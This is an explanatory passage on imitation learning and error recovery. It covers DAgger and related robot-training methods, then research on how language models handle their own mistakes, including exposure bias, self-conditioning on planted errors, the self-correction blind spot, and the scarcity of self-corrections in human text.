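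### Two games and a handwriting test

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear rule that turned the colours of a shrunken screen image into a steering angle five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With SMILe, an earlier iterative method that mixes the policies from all rounds at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

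The second test was Super Mario Bros., where the learner chose which of four buttons to press. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could calculate the consequences of each action exactly. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. With 5,000 new examples in each of 20 rounds, DAgger's Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units before dying, finishing or running out of time. Plain cloning did much worse, and again more data didn't help. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there.

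Mario also got stuck under DAgger's early policies, so the data filled with near-identical states. Letting the expert act on some steps freed Mario and made the examples more varied, and the average distance rose slightly, to 3,030. Even so, Mario typically covered only about 70 percent of a stage that an average human player would find fairly easy.

The third test, which is closer to language, was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. A model that read each letter separately got 82 percent of letters right. Adding the previous letter, always correct during training, raised this to 83.6 percent. DAgger, which trained on the model's own earlier guesses, raised it to 85.5 percent. The gain is small compared with the racing game, but mistakes also do less harm here, because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input and the model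 still receives the image of the next letter.

### People label badly when they aren't in control

In the Mario test, software supplied every label instantly and correctly, but human experts find this much harder. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives the example of a robot arm that receives 20 commands per second. A 30-second attempt contains 600 states, and for each one a person would have to estimate the right movement from a recording. This takes a lot of work and produces wrong labels.

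Labelling live is not much easier. An expert driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds and adjusts. If the learner is steering, the car doesn't respond to the driver. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues explain in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) that the expert's responses then come late and overshoot, which makes the labels worse. DAgger also requires labels for states that neither the expert nor a good learner would visit, and reaching those states with a real car may be dangerous.

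Asking the expert for help less often reduces the expert's work, and some versions of DAgger let software decide when to ask. According to *Genie Centurion* (2025), EnsembleDAgger uses several models to estimate how uncertain the policy is, while ThriftyDAgger asks a person to step in during high-risk states and keeps interventions within a set limit. But people are sensitive to delay and timing, and Spencer and colleagues point out that suddenly being asked to take control for a moment can be more tiring than driving without a break. These sudden handovers can also make the vehicle unstable.

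### Letting the person take over

The alternative is to let the expert decide when to take over. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the expert watches the learner drive, takes control when it gets into trouble, steers back to safety and then returns control. The steering wheel works normally during the correction, so the labels are as good as those from ordinary driving. The expert can also step in before the car leaves the road. The algorithm adds the expert's part of the drive to the training data.

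HG-DAgger makes no use of the time when the expert is only watching, even though the expert's decision not to intervene is also information. Spencer and colleagues use this information in Expert Intervention Learning. While the expert leaves the learner alone, the algorithm treats the learner's actions as good enough. An intervention marks the current state as bad, and the expert's driving after that shows a nearly optimal way back. The algorithm turns these judgements into constraints on a function that scores actions in each state, and the policy picks actions that score well. A learner trained this way should learn to stay near the middle of the track as well as how to get back to it.

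In tests on a real and a simulated driving task, the learner learned collision avoidance from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of steering, not counting the time the expert spent watching. The method has a more modest goal than DAgger. It is designed to find a policy that doesn't make the expert step in, and Spencer and colleagues accept that finding one that is optimal everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere. The result also depends on an attentive supervisor, since the algorithm would count any mistake the supervisor missed as acceptable driving.

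### Recovery drives in a warehouse

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers start from a model trained on a large collection of robot data, then fine-tune it for their own task, often with few demonstrations.

*InfraVLA* (Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) adapted such a model to use a building's ceiling cameras. In one simulated task, a robot had to cross a warehouse in which up to two forklifts blocked aisles, often out of sight of the robot's own camera. The demonstrations came from A*, a planning program. After the first stage of training, the robot reached its goal in 77.8 percent of tests but took the shortest route in only 44.4 percent. It often crossed to the opposite aisle when the one ahead was clear.

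The copycat problem caused this. In the demonstrations, every crossing began with the same slight turn at the same spot, so the policy learned to choose its next move based on its own heading instead of the ceiling cameras. Any small accidental turn then made it cross.

For the second stage, Vierling and colleagues let the trained policy drive from positions near the points where two demonstrated routes divide. When the robot strayed more than half a metre from the demonstrated path, the software rewound the run to a random moment between the start of the drift and when the robot crossed the half-metre limit. A* then steered the robot back from there. They added only the return to the training data.

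| Training | Reached the goal | Took the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling cameras | 73.6% | 55.6% |
| Ceiling cameras, first stage | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| More training on the decision points, no recovery data | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| Second stage with 6 recovery drives | 100% | 91.7% |
| Second stage with 24 recovery drives | 100% | 95.8% |

The improvement came from the six short drives, since the third row shows that extra training alone did not produce it. Vierling and colleagues explain that the policy's own runs contained slight turns that did not lead to a crossing, so heading no longer predicted the route. In this case, on-policy data showed the way back to the path and also exposed a false cue that the planner's tidy demonstrations had created.

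Each row comes from a single training run, and the team didn't try the second stage on its real robot. The team found that recovery data made performance worse when the starting points were chosen by hand rather than taken from states the policy had reached, but the paper gives no figures for this.

### Combining corrections with rewards

A planner can supply the correct action only where engineers have an accurate map. For folding laundry or making espresso, the expert is a person operating the robot by remote control. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains robots for such tasks. The robot first learns from demonstrations. It then practises, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who takes over to correct mistakes, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.

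A second network, the *value function*, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. Its predictions show whether a stretch of movement was worth copying. For a stretch of 50 steps, or one second,

advantage = (predicted steps remaining before) − (predicted steps remaining after) − 50

If one second of movement brings the end of the task 80 steps closer, the advantage is 30. If the robot drops a sleeve and adds 100 steps, the advantage is −150. Movements with an advantage above a threshold are marked "positive" and the rest "negative", except that operators' corrections are always marked "positive". The policy trains on all the movements, with the marks as part of its input, and in use it always receives "positive". Like the marks on the routes in the first section's grid experiment, these marks let the policy train on bad actions without producing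 them in use.

The correct action comes either from the operator or from the robot's own better actions, as scored by the value function. Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and varied laundry items per hour compared with a policy trained on demonstrations, and it roughly halved the failure rate. For cardboard box assembly, each of two rounds of practice used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. After both rounds, the robot's output was twice what it had been originally.

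Amin and colleagues don't think corrections would have been enough, because an operator who takes over disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and a correction can't teach the robot to work faster than the operator does. They note that this differs from the theory behind DAgger, which assumes that the expert's answer is right in every state. They think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone.

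Some tasks needed no corrections. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no interventions or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. This worked because the earlier policy sometimes got the fold right, so the value function had successful attempts to learn from. The experiments don't compare the same task with and without corrections, so we can't tell from them how much the corrections helped on harder tasks.

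### Choosing which actions to copy

In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge each second of movement separately, because a successful attempt can include fumbles and a failed one can include good recoveries. Their method, GR-BC, selects only from actions that a demonstrator, the policy or a person taking over has already carried out.

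GR-BC links moments from the recordings into a network. It samples one moment every half-second and links it to the next one in the same attempt. It also links moments from different attempts if they look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. A standard route-finding algorithm then works backward from the successful endings to calculate how far each moment is from success. A moment from a failed attempt can have a route to success if it resembles one from which another attempt recovered.

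The distances give each moment a progress score p between 0 and 1. If Δ is the change in p over one second of movement, the training weight is

weight = 1 + 0.5 · tanh(20 · Δ)

provided that Δ is above 0.002 and p never drops more than 0.03 below its starting value along the way. Otherwise the weight is zero. A second that raises progress by 0.05 has a weight of about 1.4, while a slip or a pause has none, even in a successful attempt.

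After a few rounds of practice and retraining, GR-BC reached an average success rate of 91 percent on four assembly tasks, including pushing a memory stick into a slot about a millimetre wide. For inserting a graphics card, the paper compares GR-BC with copying all the data equally, using three base models. After three rounds, GR-BC succeeded 92 percent of the time with the first model, compared with 63 percent for equal copying. The rates were 93 and 55 percent with the second model, and 35 and 14 percent with the third.

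The paper calls the equal-weight method "DAgger-style", but no expert labelled the states the policy reached. Whenever the policy was in control, its own actions became the labels, including its mistakes. The comparison therefore shows the harm of copying a learner's errors, but not how GR-BC would compare with DAgger itself.

GR-BC also depends on its links being correct. Two moments can look alike even when the robot can't get from one to the other, and the shortest route may not be the safest, because the map doesn't include force or the risk of collision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited ability to generalize to states unlike any in the recordings.

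### Corrections without a person

If no one has ever carried out the right action from a failed state, the training method has to generate that action. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use learned models for this in *Learning from Failure*. They train three models on videos of people handling objects, then adapt them to the robot. One is a policy, one predicts the result of an action, and one scores progress. An operator provides a small set of demonstrations for each task, but no expert supplies corrections after that.

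For each state in a failed attempt, the software looks for a state from a successful attempt with a similar appearance and progress score. It then generates several candidate actions by blending the actions the policy would take in the two states. The action from the successful state might not work on its own because the cup may be in a different place, and the action from the failed state might repeat the mistake. The prediction model estimates the outcome of each candidate, and the candidate with the best-scoring outcome becomes the training label.

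Chen and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 81 percent across seven tasks, such as taking a drink from a microwave and putting socks in a drawer, on two real robots. Plain cloning on the same demonstrations averaged 40 percent. The robots could recover from failures by carrying out the generated corrections directly, so the labels were at least sometimes right. On five of the tasks, the method succeeded in 85.3 percent of attempts, compared with 70.7 percent for a method that used the same models and data but trained on imagined runs of the policy.

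Without human corrections, Physical Intelligence's method reached 61.3 percent on the same five tasks, according to the project's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026). Marking a robot's action as bad does not show it a better one. If the robot has few successes to learn from, it may need someone or something to suggest a better action.

The suggestions can be wrong when the models behind them are inaccurate. If the prediction model incorrectly forecasts that a grasp will hold, the policy trains on a grasp that fails. To limit these errors, the software generates no correction when it can't find a similar enough successful state. The method therefore works best on failures that begin close to a success, and an expert is still needed when a robot fails in a new way, far from any successful state.

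## What do language models do after their own mistakes?

A language model that has written a wrong line can almost always write a better one next, because it can choose any token at every step, whereas a robot that has dropped a cup may have no way to pick it up again. But a model that can recover might not do so. Several years before ChatGPT, researchers began measuring whether models do.

### Exposure bias

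In pretraining, a language model always continues human text, a setup engineers call *teacher forcing*, but in use it continues its own text. This gap was first called *exposure bias*, a term that also covers the claim that the gap distorts a model's output more and more as the text gets longer. The gap is a case of the covariate shift described in earlier sections.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested for exposure bias, a drop in quality when a model continues its own text instead of real text. They trained a transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia, then had it continue passages from real articles and passages it had written itself from the same opening words. They divided the quality score of the continuations after real text by the score after the model's own text. If exposure bias were serious, this ratio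 would be well above 1 and would rise with the length of the passage. On five standard measures it never exceeded 1.01, and it barely changed between 20 and 60 words. Human raters scored the quality of continuations after 60-word passages at an average of 3.61 out of 5 for real text and 3.59 for the model's text.

Worse damage did lower the score. Shuffling the words of the real passage reduced it by 6 to 10 percent, and replacing 30 percent of them with random words reduced it by about 10 percent. But if the model kept writing after a shuffled passage, its later text improved. He and colleagues call this *self-recovery* and suspect that it keeps small errors from building up.

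The model's text became fluent again, but not necessarily accurate. In one sample, the model continued its own text about Frank Headlam, a real air force officer, by writing that he flew "jet aircraft and Mitsubishi A6M Zero fighters in large numbers", which is grammatical but almost certainly false. An open-ended article can go in many directions, so any readable continuation counts as recovery, whereas recovering in a calculation means reaching the one right total.

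*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses imitation-learning theory to argue the opposite. It reports that errors accumulate as the text gets longer, and that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, does not capture this because it reflects only the average error per step. Its example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that fell into repetition when it always chose the most probable continuation. The paper hypothesizes that accumulated error causes this repetition but does not prove it. He and colleagues drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes such loops less likely, so both findings may hold in their own settings.

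### Does every token lower the odds?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates one token at a time from what it has already written. If each step is right with probability p, the chance that n steps are all right is pⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

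longest task = ln(s) / ln(p)

Under the same formula that makes long tasks look hopeless, a model that is right on 99 percent of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one wrong step ruins the attempt. The second assumption fails if the model can recover. Suppose a model makes an error on 1 percent of steps and has probability r of repairing a standing error on each step. This is the road-and-ditch task again, so the probability that the work has no unrepaired error approaches r/(0.01 + r) after many steps.

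| Chance of repair per step (r) | Work in good order after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

LeCun's argument, in the top row, applies to tasks where a mistake is final, such as sending an email to the wrong person, and to models that never repair their mistakes. Some theory still assumes that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures a model's text against a reference using a distance that never shrinks as the texts get longer, so later tokens can't undo an earlier error.

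The other assumption, that p is constant, can be wrong in either direction. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few key tokens in a text carry much risk. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1 percent each, and the other tokens each have an error rate of 1 in 100,000. The whole answer is right 81 percent of the time, the same as if the total risk were spread evenly over all the tokens. A 10,000-token answer is right 74 percent of the time if it still has only 20 key tokens, but 12 percent of the time if the risk grows in proportion to the length. The case for optimism is therefore weaker for the many tasks in which the number of key decisions grows with length.

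The error rate can also rise because of earlier errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a simple recurrence. Let q be the error rate at a step when everything before it is correct, and let each earlier error add c to the error rate of every later step. Then

error rate at step t ≈ q · (1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 0.1 percent and c at one percentage point, the error rate at step 300 is almost 2 percent, and the expected number of errors over 300 steps is 1.9, compared with 0.3 if c were zero. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. Testing whether c is above zero for real models requires varying the errors in a model's history while holding everything else fixed.

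### A running sum with a doctored history

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt gives the model a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total.

Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent to produce that result. Qwen3-32B's error rate was lower than that at the start, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. An update counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline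 reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

Language models generally become less accurate as their input gets longer, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long history from the effect of the mistakes in it. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share would be wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, although the history was just as long. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*.

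Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the researchers added errors to it. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering didn't eliminate this drop either.

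*Thinking models*, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, were the exception. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models without thinking, which supports the second reason. Removing them works for a running sum, where the latest total is enough to continue, but many tasks need the older material.

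Telling Gemma3 models to check their previous total before continuing helped at first, until the extra text filled their context window. The same instruction barely helped Qwen3 thinking models, because they often made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The evidence from outside this artificial task is less rigorous. The researchers read annotated records of failed attempts by language-model agents and looked for cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They found this in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and web searches, 33 percent on a simulated shopping site and 48 percent in a simulated household. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong is a matter of judgement.

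### Errors that stay in place

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up on this work with a different task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each of its answers. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then changed one number in the model's history, at about step 100, to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

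The model's error rate on a clean history and its recovery rate were both zero, the combination described in the ditch example. Each count after the change was correct relative to the one before, so the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used would show no new mistakes, even though the model never recovered.

Thinking doesn't always help when the model's history contains a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. They used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Qwen3-32B solved 78 percent of these puzzles without seeing a wrong solution, 43 percent after seeing one and 25 percent after seeing two. The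 strongest models' accuracy fell much less. With one wrong solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell by about six percentage points on two sets of competition problems and hardly at all on two others.

Cheng and colleagues also found that solutions written after a wrong draft resembled that draft more than solutions written without it did. They measured this by representing each solution as a tree of operations and counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another. On most tasks, performance still dropped when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did much worse than with no draft even when it had itself concluded that the draft was wrong. The Nemotron models, by contrast, did about as well as without a draft once they had spotted the error, and sometimes better.

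These results limit the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, but they don't contradict it. In the running sum, each turn poses a small new problem, and the model can ignore its old answers. But a model that has to check a draft solution to its current problem has to read that draft closely.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in what appeared to be the assistant's own earlier turns, then asked the same question again. On spatial reasoning problems, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37 percent. In three smaller open models, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10 to 42 percent, and five lowered it by 24 to 62 percent.

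The smaller models mostly repeated the planted answer. On a set of very hard four-option science questions, a random wrong answer would match the planted one a third of the time. For Gemma-2-2B, 45 percent of wrong answers matched it after two planted turns and 98 percent after ten. Nam and colleagues had picked the planted answers at random from the wrong options, so the models were often repeating mistakes they would have been unlikely to make themselves. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that placing a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn even shifts its answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question.

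### The same error under another name

A model may fail to correct its own error because it can't produce the right answer, or because it can but doesn't. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by testing the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply, which the model then has to continue. For example, when one model's reply already contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, the model ended the reply without correcting it. When the user wrote the same thing, the model explained that the answer is 2.

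Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The blind spot is 0 percent if the model recovers equally well from its own errors and the user's, and 100 percent if it recovers only from the user's. The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error that another model inserted, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from real model-written solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

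Tsui traces this to the example answers used for fine-tuning, which, like the careful driver's recording, contain few corrections. Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "hold on", "however" and "but". In five common collections of example answers, the median answer contained none, and 95 percent of answers contained at most one. In two collections of reasoning written by thinking models, the medians were 30 and 170. "But" has many other uses, so these counts overstate the number of corrections, though the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

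Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, without training. Averaged over the three sets of problems, Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off reached the right answer 4.5 percent of the time after its own error. With "Wait" added, it did so 79 percent of the time, not far below the 89 percent it reached with thinking turned on. So the model could already make most of these corrections but tended not to start them. Because "Wait" always follows a mistake in this test, the result doesn't show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

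Tsui also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included errors and corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. More than 98 percent of the traces did not involve mathematics, yet the improvement carried over to the mathematics problems. A later section covers how far such training can go.

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two cases in the activations of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. He subtracted the average activations for the user's errors from the average for the model's own errors to get a direction. Pushing the activations away from "own error" along that direction made both models correct themselves more often, including on problem sets that weren't used to find it. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so the word appears to work through a different mechanism.

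### Mistakes that models really make

All of these errors were planted. Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made on their own in mathematics and factual questions and had left uncorrected. When Tsui put these mistakes in a user's message, the same models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

This figure and the 64.5 percent measure different things. The blind spot is the share of a model's ability to fix other people's errors that disappears when the error is its own. The natural test measures how many of the errors a model has left uncorrected it can recognise at all. If a model leaves 100 mistakes in its work, removing the blind spot would let it catch between 4 and 11 of them.

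The gap between the two results makes sense given where natural errors come from. An error like 1 + 1 = 3 is easy to spot without special knowledge, but a capable model almost never makes it. A model's real errors cluster where its knowledge is weak, and there it is no better at judging an answer than at producing one. The test also leaves out any error the model noticed and fixed while writing, which makes the model look worse at catching its own errors.

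Tsui treats the natural figure as a lower bound, since a model may not object to a user's error even when it knows enough to do so. Nam and colleagues' results support this caution. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a spatial reasoning problem, accuracy fell by an average of 39 percent, slightly more than when the wrong answer was in the assistant's own turns. Models tend to agree with users, so putting an error in the user's message isn't a neutral way to test what a model knows.

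For recovery in practice, the natural result matters at least as much as the headline one. A model has to both detect a mistake and flag it, and on these figures, failure to flag detected mistakes accounts for a measurable but possibly small part of those that survive. Unlike "Wait", a tool that supplies new information, such as a program's error message, could help with the rest.

### When the error is in the middle of an answer

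Other experiments with planted errors led to more hopeful conclusions, though their data are not very different. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a multiplication in place of a division, and the first model finished the solution. Every model also finished the same set of openings, which a different model had written. The table shows how often five of the models got the right answer on school mathematics problems.

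| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Silver and colleagues call this robust self-correction because even models without reasoning training often recovered. But in the same results, LLaMA 3.3 failed on more than half of the problems after one planted error, though it almost always got them right otherwise. "Robust self-correction" and "blind spot" are partly different names for the same middling recovery rate.

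Most of the models recovered about as often from another model's opening as from their own. The exception was QwQ, an early reasoning model, which recovered much less often from another model's opening. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ began checking its work only if the text so far was in its usual style. Its reinforcement learning seems to have linked recovery to that style, so an opening in an unfamiliar style could prevent it. R1, a much larger reasoning model from DeepSeek, did not have this problem.

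Language models can recover from an error without acknowledging it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in solutions that had originally led to the right answer and had the models continue from there. The model openly fixed the error in 27 percent of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45 percent, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in the remaining 28 percent. These figures come from using a model as the judge. A simple set of rules put the share of wrong answers at 43 percent.

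These planted errors may be easier to recover from than natural ones. Silver and colleagues point out that an error the model would never have made may stand out as unusual, and that changing a single figure leaves the overall approach intact. Recovering from the wrong choice of method in a proof requires changing the approach itself.

### Why one mistake leads to another

The explanation closest to the earlier sections, that a history full of errors is unfamiliar, would account for only some of these results. Few training documents contain a hundred running totals of which half are wrong, so the model has little to guide it when it continues such a history. That would explain a general loss of accuracy like the one that shuffled words caused. It doesn't explain why models repeat the particular wrong answer in front of them, why their new solutions share the structure of the old ones, or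 why greater size helped a lot with long histories but little with histories that contained errors.

Another possibility is that the model correctly infers that the text's author is careless. Suppose that 90 percent of authors are careful and get 1 percent of answers wrong, while the other 10 percent are careless and get half of them wrong. A good predictor gives the first answer about a 6 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10 to 85 percent, and the chance that the next answer is wrong rises to 43 percent. But if the first error comes after ten correct answers, the probability that the author is careless is below 1 percent, and the chance that the next answer is wrong is only 1.3 percent.

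This is the right prediction about a document, but it becomes a problem when the prediction is also the next action. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare self-conditioning to a drift toward a personality that makes errors. If this account is right, making a model larger shouldn't help, because larger models are better at working out what kind of text they are continuing. Reinforcement learning should help, because it rewards right answers rather than likely ones. The running-sum results match both predictions. The account fits less well with the drafts that Cheng and colleagues labelled as wrong, since a careful author might quote a bad solution before giving a good one. Simple copying probably plays a part there, as it did when the driving clones repeated their last action.

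Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why a model should not treat its own text as evidence about the world. They open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has twice said that the menu has tacos. A person who writes "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" has usually read the menu, so the sentence is good evidence about it. When a model picks the same sentence at random from several likely ones, the sentence is not evidence about the menu. If the model then treats the sentence as if a person had written it, it continues as though something it made up were true. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

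They demonstrate it with a game. One of five slot-machine arms pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The model has learned all of these probabilities, but it doesn't know which arm is best. Let θ be the best arm, a the arm the model pulls and o the result. A model that treats its own pull as if it were the expert's computes

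belief in θ after one pull ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the mistake. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so when the model pulls arm 3, it multiplies by six the odds it gives arm 3 of being the best, relative to any other arm. A loss should then divide those odds by three, but the two factors together still double them. The model can therefore lose on arm 3 repeatedly and each time assign a higher probability to arm 3 being the best. In one published run, it pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times, although arm 1 was the best.

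The correct calculation leaves out P(a | θ), because the model chose its action without knowing θ. In causal notation, the model should condition on do(a), as in the example of the rewired brake light. It can then learn from the result of its action but not from the fact that it chose that action. With this change, the model tried several arms in all three published runs and was mostly pulling the best one by the end.

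Ortega's account and the careless-author account describe the same calculation with different hidden facts, the state of the menu in the first and the quality of the author in the second. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as they would if the menu were in the prompt. In the running sum, the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer, so no fact about the task itself is hidden from the model. If self-conditioning is a delusion in that task, it must be about how careful the author is.

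A chat model can tell its own words from a user's because special markers show whose turn it is. A model that followed Ortega's rule would not treat its own earlier statements as evidence. But Tsui found that models questioned the user's errors more readily than their own, which suggests that they don't follow this rule.

More demonstrations would not remove a delusion of this kind, because the model already predicts the text correctly. Ortega and colleagues contrast it with the covariate shift that DAgger addresses, which matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Their remedy still resembles DAgger, in that an expert who knows the hidden fact labels the model's own runs. A recording can't replace the expert, because once the model chooses differently from the person in the recording, the recording no longer shows what that person would do in the model's situation.

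## Does human text show how to recover from mistakes?

Writers can delete their mistakes before anyone else sees the page, so the internet contains few examples of an error followed at once by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suspect that this is why language models so rarely correct a wrong line straight after writing it. A camera, by contrast, films any mistakes a driver makes, so a careful driver's recording lacks large ones only because the driver didn't make them.

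Editing removes some of the author's thinking along with the errors. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as a compressed version of the thinking behind it, and *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) makes the same point about expert writing in science and law. For example, a published proof gives the approach that worked but usually leaves out the ones that failed and the odd result that made the author go back and check.

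But plenty of text contains corrections. People argue on forums, teachers mark homework, programmers keep old versions of their code, and transcripts preserve what speakers said before they corrected themselves. How much a model can learn about recovery from such text depends partly on who made the mistake.

### Correcting someone else

Suppose a student writes that 17 × 6 is 112, and a teacher adds, "No, it's 102." Another student makes the same mistake while thinking aloud: "That's 112, so each of the three gets 37 and a bit. But it should come out whole. Let me redo it. 102, so 34 each." Both records contain the right product, but only the second shows what prompted the student to check and how they continued from the corrected number.

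Much of the available correction data is like the teacher's note. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* used 1,414 essays by students in Singapore who were not native English speakers. Professional instructors corrected the essays, marking where each error began and ended, its type and the right wording. A model can learn from these corrections what is wrong and what to write instead, but not how a writer might come to doubt their own faulty sentence halfway through the essay.

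Whether people are correcting their own mistakes or someone else's matters more in text than in driving. The road looks the same from its edge whoever steered the car there, so a model trained to imitate drivers can learn from an instructor's correction of a student's mistake. In text, the model can often see who is writing. A forum correction comes after a new username, so a model can learn to expect corrections when another person starts writing, which never happens in the middle of its own answer. That would fit Tsui's finding that models correct an error in a user's message more readily than the same error in their own reply.

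Code histories come closer to showing recovery, because programmers often repair what they broke themselves. They usually submit their changes as a *pull request*, a proposal to add the changes to a project, which automatic tests then check. If the tests fail, the programmer may revise the request several times before it passes. *RETRACE* (2026) points out that the finished request contains both the failures and the human changes that fixed them, but doesn't match each failure with its fix. In the paper's data, 83.7 percent of the examples involved more than one type of failure. The history also doesn't record how the programmer got from an error message to the change that fixed the error.

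For mathematics, researchers have had to create the missing examples. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) needed solutions that begin with an error, then correct it and reach the right answer. An existing collection had students' wrong solutions but no self-corrected ones, so the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 find the first error in each solution and write the rest.

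### What models learn from ordinary text

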